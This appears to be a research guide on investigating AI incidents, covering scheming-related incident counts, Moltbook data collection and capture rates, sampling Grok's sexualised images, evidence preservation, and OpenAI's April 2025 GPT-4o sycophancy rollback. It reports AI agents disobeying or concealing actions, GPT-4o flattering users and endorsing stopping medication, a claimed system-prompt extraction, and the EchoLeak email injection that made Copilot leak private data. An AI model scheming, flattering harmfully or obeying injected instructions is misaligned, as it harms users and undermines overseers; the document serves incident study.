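Some of the screenshots may be fake, and real ones may show incompetence rather than scheming. An agent that wipes the wrong drive may have misread its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that such failings could explain many of their most harmful cases. They call the 698 incidents "scheming-related", a label that also covers disobedience without concealment, so it would be wrong to report them as 698 cases of scheming.

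The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growth in the number of agents in use might, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months, but the researchers had no figure for how many agents people were running.

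The centre now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which keeps a continuing count of incidents. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But the original study had found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method is the same, the count fell by roughly half between March and June and then recovered, so the rise was less steady than the headline suggests. Eastern Eye (2026) reported in August that the year's total was more than 1,600, mostly from software developers. The observatory considers this an undercount, because an incident is counted only if someone notices the behaviour, thinks it important and posts about it on X.

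Shaffer Shane and colleagues also criticise the pace of official reporting. An emergency team may need information within hours or minutes, but databases can take weeks or months to add an incident, and the EU's AI Act allows between two and 15 days to report a serious one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Act allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California's law SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

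The criticism is fair for emergencies. These reports also go to authorities, so outside researchers may learn nothing from them even when they arrive on time. Public posts are available sooner, but the study covered five months of posts and reported on them afterwards, so it did not show that anyone could raise an alarm within minutes. The OECD's record of the study is dated 27 March, 15 days after its data ends.

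### How fast is fast enough?

Health agencies measure their own delays against a target called 7-1-7. They aim to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. For a disease not normally present, emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. Detection is the first record of the event in any system. The early response has seven parts:

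- start an investigation
- analyse who is affected and assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- treat patients and control infection in health facilities
- begin countermeasures in the community
- inform the public
- set up coordination

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) measured 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,435 events in Thailand.

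| Target met | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within seven days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within one day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within seven days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because officials in the five countries chose which events to review, while Thailand assessed all those that met its national criteria and had usable dates. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Thai law requires reports of the most dangerous diseases within three hours. Thai officials met the one-day notification target for 95 per cent of those events, but the seven-day detection target for only 71 per cent. A strict reporting deadline does little good until somebody recognises the disease. Verma (2026) sees a similar weakness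 in AI, arguing in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind what the systems can do.

An AI version would need somebody to notify. No authority is responsible for receiving researchers' reports that a new agent platform is behaving strangely, so for now researchers might notify the company, a government institute and other research teams that could save data. An AI version would also need a rule for when an event begins, such as the first dated instance of the behaviour. Its time limits would have to be much shorter. A team that noticed Moltbook's surge on 30 January, notified others the next day and then took seven more days would have finished on 7 February, well after the shutdown.

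A more useful target might be one day to notice, three hours to notify and three days for the early response. By then the team should have saved a copy of the data, written a case definition, compiled an initial line listing, checked that the behaviour is real, messaged the company, published a short note and put one person in charge. These limits are a guess, and two practice runs would probably change them.

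### Deciding to respond

A single case can justify an investigation. In 2001, the CDC and other agencies began investigating after doctors diagnosed inhalation anthrax in a photo editor whose work involved no natural exposure to it. The decision is less obvious for most AI events, and a team can base it on how severe and novel the event is, how quickly evidence could be lost, and whether outsiders can add anything.

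A published scale can help a team judge how severe an event is. The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale for loss of control, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the 2026 incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute at Level 2. This supports taking the incidents seriously, but it doesn't help a small team choose between them because they all have the same rating.

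The criteria can conflict. Moltbook did limited harm in its first days, but the case for responding was strong because it was new, its evidence could soon disappear and anyone could collect the posts. The break-in at Hugging Face was more severe and just as new, but without the companies' records an outside team could have done little at first beyond saving public statements and asking for more information. Grok's sexual deepfakes caused serious harm and the system was changing daily, but researchers could hardly test it by making more of the images.

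The team should decide whether to start saving data based on how perishable the data is, and the other criteria can wait a day. At the $75 an hour assumed in the budget above, a false alarm costs $1,200 if two people work on it for eight hours before the team catches it, and about $56,000 if five people work on it for three weeks. The larger amount is half a year's budget for events, and the team may have missed a real event during those weeks.

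Goodman and colleagues describe other drawbacks of investigating. An investigation takes up the time of the people being investigated, and small clusters of disease often lead to no firm conclusion. More sensitive surveillance also produces more false alarms. An AI team that announces a false alarm adds to the confusion it meant to reduce, and people may ignore its next warning.

Waiting is also risky. During an outbreak of diarrhoea at Crater Lake National Park in 1975, officials delayed control measures by one day to get better data, and faced a congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up. A team can limit both risks by deciding beforehand when it will stop. For example, it might close the investigation if two days of searching find no probable cases, and publish a paragraph saying so.

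### Where the comparison with disease fails

A falling case count is harder to interpret than in an epidemic, because the company may have repaired the model, added a filter that hides the behaviour, or shut down the service. All three look the same on a chart of cases by date, so the line listing should record every known change to the system and when it happened.

Researchers often do not know the total population, whereas epidemiologists can usually find out roughly how many people live in a town. If 50 agents on Moltbook had called for harm, they would have been 0.8 per cent of the 6,159 that Holtz found active by 31 January, but 0.003 per cent of the 1.5 million accounts that the site claimed soon afterwards. With private systems, outsiders may not even know the number of cases. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and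 Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. The observatory counted a little over 300 in July. The two numbers cover different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that public posts reveal only a small part of what the companies see.

People and agents also react to what researchers publish. This happens to some extent with disease, where publicity helps investigators find patients but can also persuade patients of a cause before anyone interviews them. With AI, publicity can create new cases. Users try the prompt they have read about, owners tell their agents to produce something equally shocking, and agents that read the web may repeat the report. A team should finish saving its first copy of the data before publishing anything, and count cases that appear after publication separately.

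## Collecting data from a live platform

A team needs a program that requests new material from the platform at regular intervals and stores the results. The best documented example is the Moltbook Observatory, which Sushant Gautam and Michael Riegler built at SimulaMet, a research centre in Oslo. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, they had it running and had finished a first risk assessment four days after Moltbook's launch. That assessment, *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), used 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours.

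### How the Observatory works

The collector only reads data and never posts, comments or votes, so it can't influence the agents it is recording. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) gives the collector's default schedule. It requests the 50 newest posts from Moltbook's API every two minutes and refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes. Once an hour, it updates the list of communities and saves the site's own totals for agents, posts and comments.

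Everything goes into a SQLite database, a single file on an ordinary computer. A script periodically exports the database to dated files, one per day for each kind of record. The script records where the last export stopped and exports everything newer. It also re-exports the last seven days of posts, comments and profiles (30 days for communities), because a post's score and comment count keep changing after the first copy. Each post has a unique identifier, so when the same post appears twice, the script keeps only the latest copy.

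This gives a tidy dataset but loses earlier versions of records. If someone used Moltbook's early security flaw to edit a post, the new version would replace the original in the export. Gautam and colleagues also have no count of the records that changed or the duplicates the script removed. A new team would do better to keep every version with the time it was retrieved. Proving that nobody has altered the files since then is a separate task. Disk space is not an obstacle, since the published files for 78 days total 1.45 GiB compressed.

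### The capture rate

The capture rate is the share of all relevant items that a collector recorded. At its default speed, the collector requests the newest 50 posts every two minutes, so it can record at most 36,000 a day. On the median day in March and April 2026, the Observatory recorded 20,421 posts, well below this limit. For 9 February, however, Gautam and colleagues give 371,085 posts, of which the collector could have caught at most 9.7 per cent at that speed. Posts were arriving at an average of about 258 a minute, so each request would have covered only the last 12 seconds of each two-minute interval.

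The posts a collector misses during a surge differ from those on a quiet day, so losing them skews the data. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 96 per cent of the posts on 9 February were automatic entries for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Suppose a collector limited to 36,000 posts a day recorded that day and one day of median volume with no such entries. Token entries would make up 61 per cent of its data, although their true share over the two days would be about 91 per cent.

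The limit came from the collector's settings. Tunguz's *moltbook participation inequality* describes a crawler that made one request a second. At 50 posts a request, that speed would have covered all of 9 February in about two hours. A check against the database would have caught the problem as it happened. If none of the 50 posts in a request is already stored, the collector has probably missed some and should page backwards until it reaches a stored post.

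The figure of under 10 per cent is doubtful, though. Gautam and colleagues also use 371,085 in their chart of the archive's daily volume, and a collector limited to 36,000 posts a day could not have stored that many. The archive's total doesn't fit that limit either. It has 2.6 million posts up to 14 April. If the days from 1 March were mostly near the median, they account for about 0.9 million, which leaves about 1.7 million for the previous 33 days, when the default settings allow no more than 1.2 million. Someone probably ran the collector faster for a while or went back later for the missing posts. If so, the archive may be nearly complete for 9 February, but users can't tell because they have only the default settings to go by.

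### Why comments are harder

Moltbook's API lists new posts in batches, but a crawler has to request comments one post at a time. At one request per second, fetching the comments takes nearly six hours for a median day's posts and would take more than four days for the posts of 9 February.

In the Observatory's archive, 728,759 posts have a comment count above zero, but only 173,157 of them (23.8 per cent) have any comments in the archive. Gautam and colleagues attribute this gap to limits on requests and to starting comment collection on 2 February, after they had begun collecting posts. The late start can't explain much of the gap. One of the datasets that Feng and colleagues list has about 111,000 posts up to 2 February. Even if all of those had comments, they would be about a fifth of the 555,602 posts whose comments are missing from the archive.

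The 23.8 per cent figure is generous, because a post with 500 comments counts even if the archive has only one of them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used a separate crawler to collect 6.7 million comments up to 9 March. The Observatory had 1.2 million five weeks later, so it had collected at most 18 per cent of the comments.

Long discussions cause further trouble, since the API returns no more than 100 comments per request. When the team behind *Let There Be Claws* (2026) asked for later pages of a busy thread, it often got the same top comments again. Zerhoudi and colleagues made a second pass over 7,243 busy threads. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia pieced together one thread of 113,707 comments, but they guarantee completeness only for posts with fewer than 100. Posts at or over that limit are just 0.49 per cent of the total and have about 62 per cent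 of the comments. They left those posts out when they studied the shape of conversations, so their results describe ordinary threads and leave the biggest ones open. (About half of all the comments they stored came from spam floods on 33,578 posts. A team might be glad to lose those, provided it knew that it had.)

### A silent platform or a broken collector?

*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) used the Observatory's data from the first week to measure how often agents replied to one another. The archive has a 41.7-hour gap in comments, from 10:37 UTC on 31 January to 04:20 on 2 February. Either the agents had stopped commenting or the collector had stopped recording comments. The archive has 38,166 posts from the same hours, which suggests a fault in the collector, but Eziz had no independent record of when Moltbook was working and could not rule out that the agents had stopped commenting.

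Later evidence more or less confirms that the agents kept commenting during the gap in the archive. The gap ends on the day Gautam and colleagues say comment collection began. The archive has 2,856 comments from before the gap, close to the 2,812 in the first risk assessment, so they probably came from one early download. altsoph's *Moltbook Anatomy* records that Moltbook's own counter showed 232,813 comments about three days after the launch.

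The archive may already contain enough data to tell whether agents were commenting during the gap. The collector saved the site's totals every hour, including the number of comments, and 39 of those readings fall inside the gap. If the comment total rose from one reading to the next, agents were commenting between them.

Eziz's main result changes little when only comments from after the gap are used. Of those, 9.71 per cent got a direct reply, against 9.60 per cent in the full data, and the median reply took 4.55 seconds in both. The gap was a bigger problem when Eziz tested whether activity across Moltbook followed the four-hour cycle on which agents supposedly checked the site, because the longest unbroken stretch of data was 63.5 hours, or fewer than 16 cycles. Checking the effect of the gap also can't account for comments the collector missed at other times. Missed replies make some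 comments look unanswered, so the true share of comments with replies is probably higher than Eziz found.

Li drew much more from an overlapping interval. After the reported shutdown ended on 3 February, Li treated the order in which agents returned as a natural experiment. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this as support for treating irregular timing as a sign of human control.

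But Eziz's comments run without a break from 04:20 on 2 February until the evening of 4 February. The dataset with 111,000 posts up to 2 February is also hard to reconcile with the shutdown, because Jiang and colleagues had found only 44,411 posts by the end of January. That leaves roughly 67,000 posts for two days when, according to Li, agents were locked out most of the time. Moltbook may well have gone down for some hours, but the "restart" in Li's data could partly be the end of a gap in collection. In that case, the early returners are the accounts that the crawler happened to see first. Li warns that errors may remain because of extreme time pressure.

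### Many papers, fewer datasets

Several of the Moltbook papers that had appeared by the end of February used the same data, so agreement among them is not independent replication. Manik and Wang, Eziz, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) all used the Observatory's archive, downloaded on different dates. *Autoreflection* (2026) used a dataset compiled by Xirui Li, which Li, Li and Zhou had already used for a paper on whether agents become socialised. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a public copy on GitHub. Feng and colleagues merged ten public datasets, including the Observatory's, De Marzo's and Jiang's, so a match between their counts and any of those three is only weak confirmation.

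Sharing data is sensible, but papers that use the same dataset also inherit its faults. Manik and Wang's finding about how agents answered risky instructions depends on the comments in their copy, which had only 5,712. The copy used in *Agents in the Wild* ran to 5 February and had 345,580 comments.

The table compares the main collections, including the one in *Behind the Prompt* (2026). The two Observatory rows show the same archive at different dates.

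| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 January | 44,411 | – |
| Tunguz | from 28 January | 98,353 | – |
| GitHub copy used by Li, Ma and colleagues | to 4 February | 122,438 | – |
| Observatory, as used in *Agents in the Wild* | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 |
| Xirui Li's dataset, as used in *Autoreflection* | 27 January–8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 |
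| *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January–8 February | 370,737 | 3,882,705 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 |
| Observatory, April release | 27 January–14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January–6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 |

Two of these collections end on 8 February, but one has 28 per cent more posts and more than twice as many comments as the other. The average number of comments per post is 6.3 in Xirui Li's data, 10.5 in *Behind the Prompt* and 2.5 in the Observatory's early copy. This average mostly reflects how the crawler collected the data rather than how agents behaved.

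Even a stated capture rate needs checking. *Behind the Prompt* reports capturing 51.7 per cent of the roughly 717,541 posts on Moltbook at the time of collection. The 346,804 missing posts are close to the number that appeared on 9 February, the day after the dataset ends. The team may have read the site's total after those posts appeared. If so, the dataset covers much more than 51.7 per cent of the posts made up to 8 February.

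Crawls can also give different dates for the same event. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the big surge in posting to 11 and 12 February, with up to 148,897 posts a day, and attribute it to a change in the instructions Moltbook gave its agents. In the Observatory's data and in Feng and colleagues' merged set, the surge came on 9 February and was more than twice as large. If that earlier date is right, a change in instructions on the 11th came too late to cause the surge.

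Researchers can use two fully separate crawls to estimate the total number of posts, including those both crawls missed. In an invented example, one crawl has 30,000 posts, the other has 40,000, and 20,000 appear in both. The second crawl therefore caught two-thirds of the first's posts. If it also caught two-thirds of all posts, there were about 60,000 in total. The estimate is too low when both crawlers fail during the same surges, as they probably do on a platform like Moltbook.

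### Sampling: the Grok images

Sometimes a team can't collect or examine everything and has to work from a sample, as researchers did with the sexualised pictures that Grok produced on X around New Year 2026.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled about 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. From this, the Center estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

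AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had already analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, also with automated labelling. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics published only these percentages and did not estimate how many such images Grok had produced in total.

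X announced on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That month, xAI was answering press enquiries with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Neither the announcement nor the message included a count to compare with the estimates.

The scaling is simple. If *N* is the number of images, *n* the size of a random sample and *p* the share of the sample with some feature, the estimated total *T* and its 95 per cent margin of error *M* are

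$$T = N p, \qquad M = 1.96 \, N \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *N* at 4.6 million, *n* at 20,000 and *p* at 0.65, the total is 2.99 million, give or take about 30,000, or 1 per cent. The same formula gives an estimate for children of 23,000, give or take 4,500, or about 20 per cent. This estimate is much less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

A team can also use the formula to work out how many items to sample for a chosen margin of error. Jiang and colleagues wanted a margin of five percentage points for any share up to a half, which requires 384 posts, or 381 after correcting for the size of their collection.

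The margin covers only random sampling error, and the Grok estimates have larger errors, the biggest of which comes from the definition. The New York Times made its own estimate for nine of the same days and found that at least 41 per cent of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Times counted only women and meant its figure as a conservative minimum. The two estimates may both be right, even though they differ by 1.2 million images, forty times the sampling margin.

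Next comes the classifier. If it misses a share *m* of the sexualised images and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and the observed share is *q*, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

If both error rates are 5 per cent, an observed share of 65 per cent means a true share of 66.7 per cent. The correction adds about 77,000 images to the estimate, more than twice the sampling margin. Classifier errors can ruin an estimate for a rare category. If a sample of 20,000 images contained none from the category, a classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would still flag about 100. People can remove these false positives by checking every flagged image, which is feasible for a hundred images, though strict laws apply when the images are of children.

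The third problem is coverage, because the 4.6 million images were only those on X, and people could also make pictures privately in Grok's separate app. If they made another million there, the true total could be up to a million higher, and a larger sample from X would not narrow that range.

Collecting late also misses content that is no longer public. By 15 January, only 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available in public posts. A team that first sampled that day might have estimated fewer than 7,000 such images instead of 23,000.

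The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs either. Its total of 3 million therefore includes pictures of invented people and pictures that were already revealing, so it is not a count of real people's photographs that Grok undressed.

### The first day

Most of these problems are cheap to avoid in the first hours and impossible to repair afterwards. A reasonable order of work would be:

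1. **Start recording before settling the research question.** Run a read-only collector on the newest posts and keep the API's raw replies. Riegler's advice is that "data has to be collected from the very beginning". The person behind *moltbook data repository* first planned to publish a copy of the site every hour, then changed this to every five minutes.
2. **Save what surrounds the posts.** This means the site's own counters, agents' profiles and any instructions the platform gives to agents. Moltbook's agents fetched a file of instructions every 30 minutes or so. Zerhoudi and colleagues later had to reconstruct six changes to these instructions from 41 copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.
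3. **Fetch older posts with a second program.** It can work backwards to the launch without interrupting the first. Comments on busy threads need another pass a day or two later.
4. **Log every outage.** Write down when it began and ended, what caused it, and whether the site itself was up, which someone can check from another connection. *The MeLa BitChute Dataset* (2022), about a video-sharing site, has a list of known failures like this. Its creators trusted the trends in their video data but told readers not to draw conclusions from the comment trends for 2020.
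5. **Record what was not collected.** On Moltbook that would include posts deleted before the first request, comments beyond the API's limit, and communities the crawler never visited. Tunguz's crawl covered 100 communities, when Jiang and colleagues had already found more than 12,000.
6. **Work out the capture rate for each hour.** Divide the number of new posts in the database by the rise in the site's own counter. A daily average can look healthy when the collector has missed most of the busiest hour.

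## Preserving evidence that others can check

A team that collects posts or model outputs also has to save them in a form that outsiders can check months later. The closest thing to a standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It advises investigators on saving online material, such as videos of war crimes, so that a court can use it.

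For a web page, the protocol's minimum is the address, the HTML source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. Ideally, investigators also save embedded pictures and videos, the surrounding comments, and a record of who collected the page, when, and from which machine and account. If material looks likely to disappear, they should save the most reliable version they know of and keep checking it.

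This minimum works well for a Moltbook post but is not enough for a model's answer, which also depends on settings that don't appear on the page.

### What to save about a model's answer

To check a claim about a model, another researcher has to give the same input to the same system and see how often similar answers come back. For that, the team should save:

- the exact input and output, including attached files and, from an API, the raw reply
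- the full conversation, because earlier turns affect later answers
- the most specific model identifier available, with the date, time and time zone
- the interface, such as the website, the phone app or the API
- the system prompt, if known (the operator's instructions to the model, usually hidden from users), and how the team obtained it
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word
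- the tools the model could use, and what each tool returned
- the number of attempts, including those that failed to produce the behaviour
- the state of the account, including its subscription, stored memories and custom instructions

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, showed how much a chatbot's behaviour can vary with the interface and the date of testing. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the website and through the API, using the API model names that OpenAI provides for studying the website's models. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. When they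 tested the same API model name two months apart, the behaviour reversed completely.

The figure of 40 is uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But a claim about "ChatGPT" that omits the interface and date could easily be true of one version and false of another.

People most often leave out the number of attempts, which a screenshot of the model's answer doesn't show. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time, a user who tries five times has a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and a user who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance.

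Researchers used to make a model's answers less random by setting the temperature, the main sampling setting, to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the 21 October 2026 version of its API rejects temperature and two related settings. A team testing a current Claude model should note this, run the same input many times and save every answer.

### What each technique proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns the text "hello world" into a string beginning b94d27b9, and "Hello World" into one beginning a591a6d4. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches one recorded a year ago, and nobody could have altered that record, the file has not changed.

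A file that matches its hash may still be a forgery. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to ask his doctor before he stops taking his medication. He uses his browser's editing tools to change the answer on his screen to "stop taking it today", saves the page and hashes the file. A team receives the file and the hash, recalculates the hash and gets a match. The match shows that the file is the one he hashed, but he had already changed the answer by then.

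OHCHR's guidance on storage uses "authenticity" to mean that an item has not changed since the investigator collected it. Verification is a separate step, in which investigators examine the source, the file and the content to decide whether the item is what it appears to be.

| Technique | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive file | What the site's server sent, in a form others can replay | That nobody edited the file afterwards |
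| Hash | That the file is unchanged since hashing | That it was genuine when hashed |
| Trusted timestamp | That the file existed by a certain time | That it was genuine, or how old it was |
| Independent copies | That the site gave separate collectors the same content | Who or what wrote it |
| Custody log | Who held the file and what they did with it | That the people who kept the log were honest |

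A web archive file, usually in WARC format, stores the server's replies and the requests that produced them, so it contains much more than a screenshot. For a trusted timestamp, the team sends a hash of the file to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never receives the file, so this also works for private messages. Copies count as independent only if people fetched them from the site separately, so reposts of one screenshot count as a single copy.

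All this takes a few minutes a day once an engineer has set it up. A script can hash each new file, put the hashes in a list, and send the hash of the list to a timestamp service. The team can also post the list's hash publicly, which commits the team to the data without revealing any of it. Each new version of a record should go into a new file. If an export keeps only the latest version, as the Moltbook Observatory's does, nobody can use it to check the hashes of earlier versions.

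OHCHR recommends leaving the original untouched and analysing a copy. It repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place, and suggests regularly checking the hashes of random files. A custody log can be a plain table with a row for each action, recording who did what, when, to which file, and the file's hash. The log should include deletions, since a team may have to remove personal data and will later need to explain the gap.

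### Fake screenshots from Moltbook

Some of the most widely shared evidence from Moltbook would have failed simple checks. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, traced several of the most viral screenshots and found that they were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the platform.

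To check whether a post existed, a researcher can search for its text on the live site and in copies made at the time. The author may have deleted a post that is missing from the live site, but a post missing from a good copy made within minutes of its supposed publication is probably fake. A collector that captures 95 per cent of posts would miss a real one one time in 20. Two such collectors would both miss it one time in 400 if their failures were unrelated, and more often if both failed during the same surge.

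A post from a marketing account is harder to catch, because it really was on the site and every technique in the table could confirm that. The researcher has to check who controlled the account. On Moltbook, a Twitter account controlled each agent, so a researcher could see whether the owner had something to sell. That would give the owner a motive to write the post but wouldn't prove that they did.

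### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, put the whole episode at about three and a half days.

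Users had posted many examples by then. ChatGPT reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. Models sometimes invent such text, so an extracted prompt is better evidence if several people independently obtain the same words.

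In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May was much better, and described several changes that had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the problem. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

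The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Outsiders couldn't check that explanation without the training data and the intermediate versions of the model.

The dates also show that a screenshot alone is often not enough to identify what produced a reply. During the release and the withdrawal, two people asking the same question could have reached different versions. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder (2025). From late Sunday, the faulty model ran with a changed system prompt. A screenshot's date identifies both the model and the prompt only if it falls between Friday and late Sunday, a period of about two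 days. Even then, the reply may depend on the account, because OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

Users' memories are a poor substitute for saved answers. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's timeline. Without dated conversations, researchers can't tell whether the user mixed up the dates or noticed a later change.

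### What outsiders could still test

The faulty version never had its own public name. Developers could reach ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o through the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, but that name moved from version to version, so it presumably pointed to the older model again after the rollback. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the last dated version of GPT-4o is from 20 November 2024, five months before the update. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing that it would (OpenAI, 2026), and removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days later.

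After the withdrawal, outsiders could reread saved conversations and ask the restored version the same questions. They could also give that version the extracted system prompt to see how much flattery the prompt produced without the new weights. But nobody outside OpenAI could measure how often the faulty version had encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked soon afterwards whether ChatGPT was fixed. A test could show how sycophantic the restored version was, but measuring any improvement would have required results from the withdrawn version.

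An open-weight model would not have vanished in this way. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the ChatGPT-4o endpoint is gone, but anyone with a copy of Kimi K2, the open model that played the user, can still run it. Keeping the weights isn't always enough, though. A researcher also needs the system prompt, the settings and the software that ran the model, and the largest models need several expensive chips. The download also would not include any filter a company had put around the model.

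### What companies keep

Anthropic has made the firmest promise to preserve closed models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits it to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In November 2025, the AI commentator Zvi described this in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as going beyond anything at other AI labs. Anthropic could therefore rerun an old model for an investigator, but outsiders have no right to use one.

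Requests to retired Claude models fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest Opus model when Moltbook opened, will retire on 22 January 2027, so anyone who wants to rebuild a Moltbook agent with it has less than two months to do so.

The main exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and to others who apply for API access. Anthropic intends to grant those applications liberally but has not committed to doing the same for every model.

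OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, though it may give less if safety or compliance requires it. It gave three months' notice for the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team after a shutdown, but its retirement policy has no separate arrangement for researchers.

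Notice periods help with planned retirements, but they would not have helped with the sycophantic update, because OpenAI withdrew it as an emergency repair. When a model misbehaves, researchers should assume they have only hours to test it and run their most important questions first.

Retirements also affect studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on the same day as the last dated versions of GPT-4o, five months after the study appeared. After that, anyone checking the classifications will need the saved outputs or another model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way, and Anthropic may retire it as early as 5 February 2027.

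### Logs of what agents did

When an agent causes harm, its final output rarely explains what went wrong. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public notices describe what happened but not how or why the agent complied. To find that out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts the system built from it, the model's written reasoning and the record of Microsoft's fix.

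They propose that developers, and companies that deploy agents, include some information in every incident report and share more sensitive material only with investigators who ask for it. "Scaffolding" in the table means the code that connects the model to its users and tools.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, including reasoning, times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
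| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as temperature | Training and test documentation, a log of changes for each version, secure access to the model and scaffolding |
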